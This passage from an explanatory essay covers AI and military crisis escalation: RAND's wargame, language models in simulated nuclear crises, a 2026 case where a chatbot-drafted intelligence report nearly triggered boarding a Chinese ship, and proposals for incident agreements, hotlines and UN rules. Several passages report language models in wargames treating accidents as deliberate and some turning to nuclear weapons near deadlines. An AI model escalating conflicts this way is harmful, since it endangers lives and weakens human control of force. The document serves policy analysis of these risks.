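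In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the language models tended to treat a rival's accident as deliberate. But they had no way to investigate, and the game went on to the next turn regardless of how they interpreted the accident.

So each step is possible, and several have happened separately, but nobody knows how often all five would happen together. Sisson points out in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any kind of military crisis caused by AI. Much of the literature therefore works with imagined cases. For example, Leys constructs five scenarios in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* in which autonomous weapons might change a crisis between the United States and an adversary. Scenarios like these can show that a danger is coherent, but they provide very little evidence of how likely it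 is.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to act out the argument, a game that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran before the current generation of AI systems existed. The game was set in an imagined future East Asia where autonomous weapons were common, and players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea.

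The players could choose how much their machines would do without a person's approval. Some gave their machines more freedom to show the other side that they were serious, much as a driver in the game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. A rival who sees this knows that human hesitation won't hold the machines back. But the signal works only because the machines really will act on their own, including in situations their owners didn't foresee. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

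The players also tended to find crewed forces better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. A government that puts its own sailors at risk shows that it has something to lose. A state that replaces its crews with machines may make accidents less serious but an attack more tempting.

RAND also found, in work that DefenceTalk reposted, that deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people but now involves several more kinds of understanding. If each side has one commander and one machine, each of the four has to understand both members of the other side, which makes eight relationships between the sides instead of two. Each commander also has to know what their own machine will do, and each machine has to interpret what its commander wants.

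One game can't show how likely any of this is. With different players or a different first incident, the machines might never have fired. No autonomous weapon took part, so people had to work out what the machines would do, and their ideas about machine behaviour shaped the result. The researchers recommended gaming out more scenarios and checking each new system, and each new way of using it, for its potential to escalate a conflict.

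More recent games have used AI players, who led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). The paper's subtitle, "We Don't Know. We Should Find Out," is a fair description of the whole field. A language model might escalate in a game because of its training, the wording of its instructions or the scoring, and only the effects of training would carry over to a battlefield.

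### Why machines might make war less likely

Some people think that armed machines could make crises safer, and they have four main reasons. The evidence for them varies a lot.

Programmers can give a machine a fixed rule, such as never to fire first, and it won't disobey because it is angry or wants a medal. But the rule is only as reliable as the sensors the machine uses to apply it. Suppose two rivals each keep 500 armed machines on watch for 1,000 hours, all with orders to fire only if attacked. If each machine has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of wrongly concluding that it is under attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fire. Its target will then be under attack and will fire back, as its own rule allows.

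The second reason is that machines don't panic. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it isn't sure what it is looking at. A soldier may shoot because waiting could get him killed. This argument is strongest for a single cheap machine and much weaker for a whole fleet. If waiting would lose a navy all its uncrewed ships, even a calm admiral has good reason to program them to shoot early. The language models in Payne's games presumably felt no fear, and some of them still turned to nuclear weapons when a deadline approached.

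The third reason, that fewer lives are at stake, has the best evidence. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals play through a crisis in which a rival shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone responded less aggressively. The rest of the crisis was the same, so the difference is probably due to the missing crew.

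Two real confrontations fit this result. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". That December, a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the militia it held responsible, and within a week, after protesters had attacked its embassy in Baghdad, it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Much else had changed in six months, so the two cases only illustrate the result.

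A smaller reaction to each loss doesn't guarantee a smaller risk overall. Governments may send drones where they wouldn't send pilots, and rivals may be quicker to shoot at them. If a lost drone were one fifth as likely to start a war as a lost pilot, but there were ten times as many losses, the total risk would double. Lin-Greenberg's result also covers only attacks on machines, not cases where a machine endangers people, for example by mistakenly sinking a crewed ship. A government may not forgive such an attack just because software chose the target, particularly if it suspects the rival of using the software as an excuse.

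The last reason is that automated threats may be more credible. If a government promises to retaliate, its rival may doubt that anyone would actually give the order. Handing the decision to a machine removes that doubt. *Out of the Loop* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, tested this idea with survey experiments on British members of parliament and the public. The scenario was a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia made nuclear threats. An automated nuclear threat could be more credible than one that a person would have to carry out, and could make respondents more willing to back down.

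Schwartz and Horowitz see this as a warning, because it gives aggressive governments a reason to automate. Even a credible threat makes war less likely only if the rival understands it. A rival that hasn't heard about the machine, or doesn't believe in it, may well not give way. If both sides automate their threats, neither can back down.

### When people act on a machine's mistake

In September 2026, a CNN story seemed to show that AI had nearly caused a war. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

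An analyst at a US special operations command had put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This second step may have done as much harm as the first, because readers who might have questioned a chatbot's answer saw the kind of document that officers read and trust every day.

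Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake about the cargo, and called the operation off.

The evidence in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) comes from anonymous sources. The claim that the intelligence report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and boarding a merchant ship wouldn't necessarily have led to war. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, didn't immediately respond to questions.

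People made every decision after the report went out, and there was no Chinese system on the other side, so this was not a case of one machine misreading another. It calls for a different remedy from a flash war, in which people act too late. Here people were saved by having time, but for most of that time they had no reason to doubt the document. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led them to check it days earlier. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and sources said there is no single standard for checking what AI systems produce.

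An experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), helps explain why people miss such mistakes. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A military that quickly gives everyone chatbots will have many people in the middle group.

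The two dangers can also combine. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have had to work out why, and the true explanation, that an analyst had believed a chatbot, would have sounded like a lie.

### An agreement on incidents

In 1972, after years of dangerous provocations between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to signal their manoeuvres, banned simulated attacks on the other side's vessels, and had the two navies meet every year to review incidents. Horowitz and Scharre, in a 2021 report for the think tank CNAS, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. They think the risk of accidents is real, though they consider talk of an AI arms race overblown because militaries are adopting AI much as they adopted computers.

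An agreement like this would address the mistakes that two machines make in predicting each other's next move. It would set a single rule about who gives way, which the two vehicle fleets in the first section lacked. Such rules suit machines well because a navy can install them on every ship at once and doesn't have to rely on each captain's temper. The agreement wouldn't help if one machine failed to recognise the other as a vehicle, as happened when Talos encountered Skynet. A state could also exploit the agreement by learning exactly when its rival's machines will give way and then repeatedly forcing them to do so.

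No such agreement appears to be in force. The same report also makes a smaller suggestion, that states mark their machines to show how autonomous they are. A rival could then tell whether a person or a program was likely to respond to a warning, though states have reasons to mark their machines falsely.

### Keeping people in charge of some actions

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, put forward a longer list in the discussion with Chinese experts that Sisson's essay opened. The exchange grew out of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Each of these measures deals with a different misreading:

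| Kahl's proposal | Misreading it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Give notice of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems | Taking a drill for preparations to attack |
| Require a person's approval for any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as one side's ships shadowing the other's | Taking a software fault for an order |
| Set standard procedures for contacting each other when a machine does something unintended | Taking an accident for an attack |
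| Agree how to verify voices and texts on official channels | Taking a fake message for a real one |

The second proposal addresses the weak point in the flash-war argument. If both sides keep the promise, a shot fired during a routine encounter must result from either a person's decision or a serious malfunction, and the fourth step can't escalate out of control at machine speed. Each side gives up less if the promise applies only in peacetime, because neither expects to need a half-second response while following a rival's frigate. But the promise would lapse just as a crisis became dangerous, and the two sides might disagree about when it had lapsed.

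Kahl also explains that such promises are hard to check because an inspector can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. The openness needed to find out could reveal weaknesses and invite spying. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, adds that the person supposedly in control often does little more than give formal approval, with no real chance to intervene. The Patriot crew had this limited kind of control.

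In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi made one promise of this kind when they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out the most dangerous automatic response, but it is a political statement with no way to check compliance. The other proposals were still only ideas when Kahl made them.

In September 2026, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University extended the principle in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only people to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. The victim of such an attack might be unable to tell whether it was ordered or caused by a malfunction, and might have only minutes to decide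 how to respond. Jiang wants explicit red lines around nuclear systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, the two governments could agree to the same wording but interpret it differently, each believing that the other's machines were under tighter human control than they were.

Neither government had endorsed the proposals when the newspaper described them. It reports that the American side worries about restraints slowing down its technology.

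### A telephone line for accidents

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a US–China channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* advertised a discussion of how the two governments were moving forward with the channel. They have agreed to it in principle, but it isn't clear whether it was working by then or how far it covers weapons.

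A hotline is for the fifth step, when people are trying to work out what a machine's action meant. It does nothing for the fourth, because two machines can exchange hundreds of responses before anyone has picked up the receiver. Its value also depends on whether the other side believes what it hears. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B ordered a shot and that B's machine fired by mistake, and then gets a message from B. The percentages in the middle columns are guesses about how often B would behave in this way:

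| What B does next | If it was a mistake | If B ordered it | A's new estimate that it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it was a mistake | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Says so and pulls its other machines back | 80% | 10% | 89% |

An apology alone changes little, because a government that had attacked on purpose would often apologize too. Pulling back is more convincing because an attacker would lose something by doing it. Hotline rules that spell out such steps in advance would be more useful than the hotline itself.

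A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar who took part in the Brookings exchange, argues that measures like these depend on first rebuilding some basic trust. He may be too pessimistic. Although the Americans and Soviets trusted each other very little, they signed their agreement on incidents at sea because their ships kept nearly ramming each other.

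### The United Nations talks

In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do about lethal autonomous weapons, which they had been discussing for more than ten years. The convention is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

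The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty right away.

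The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons would do more to prevent unwanted escalation than banning those that target people, because it would remove the machines whose actions a rival is least able to anticipate. But the ban would be difficult to apply, because a weapon may be predictable in its maker's tests and become unpredictable only when it encounters another side's autonomous weapons. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that states should regulate anyway, because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits.

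The campaign for a treaty has mostly been about protecting people from machines that choose whom to kill. A treaty written for that purpose could leave out much of the danger described here. An interceptor that only catches other drones may not count as a lethal weapon, and two uncrewed ships could start shooting at each other without either aiming at a person.
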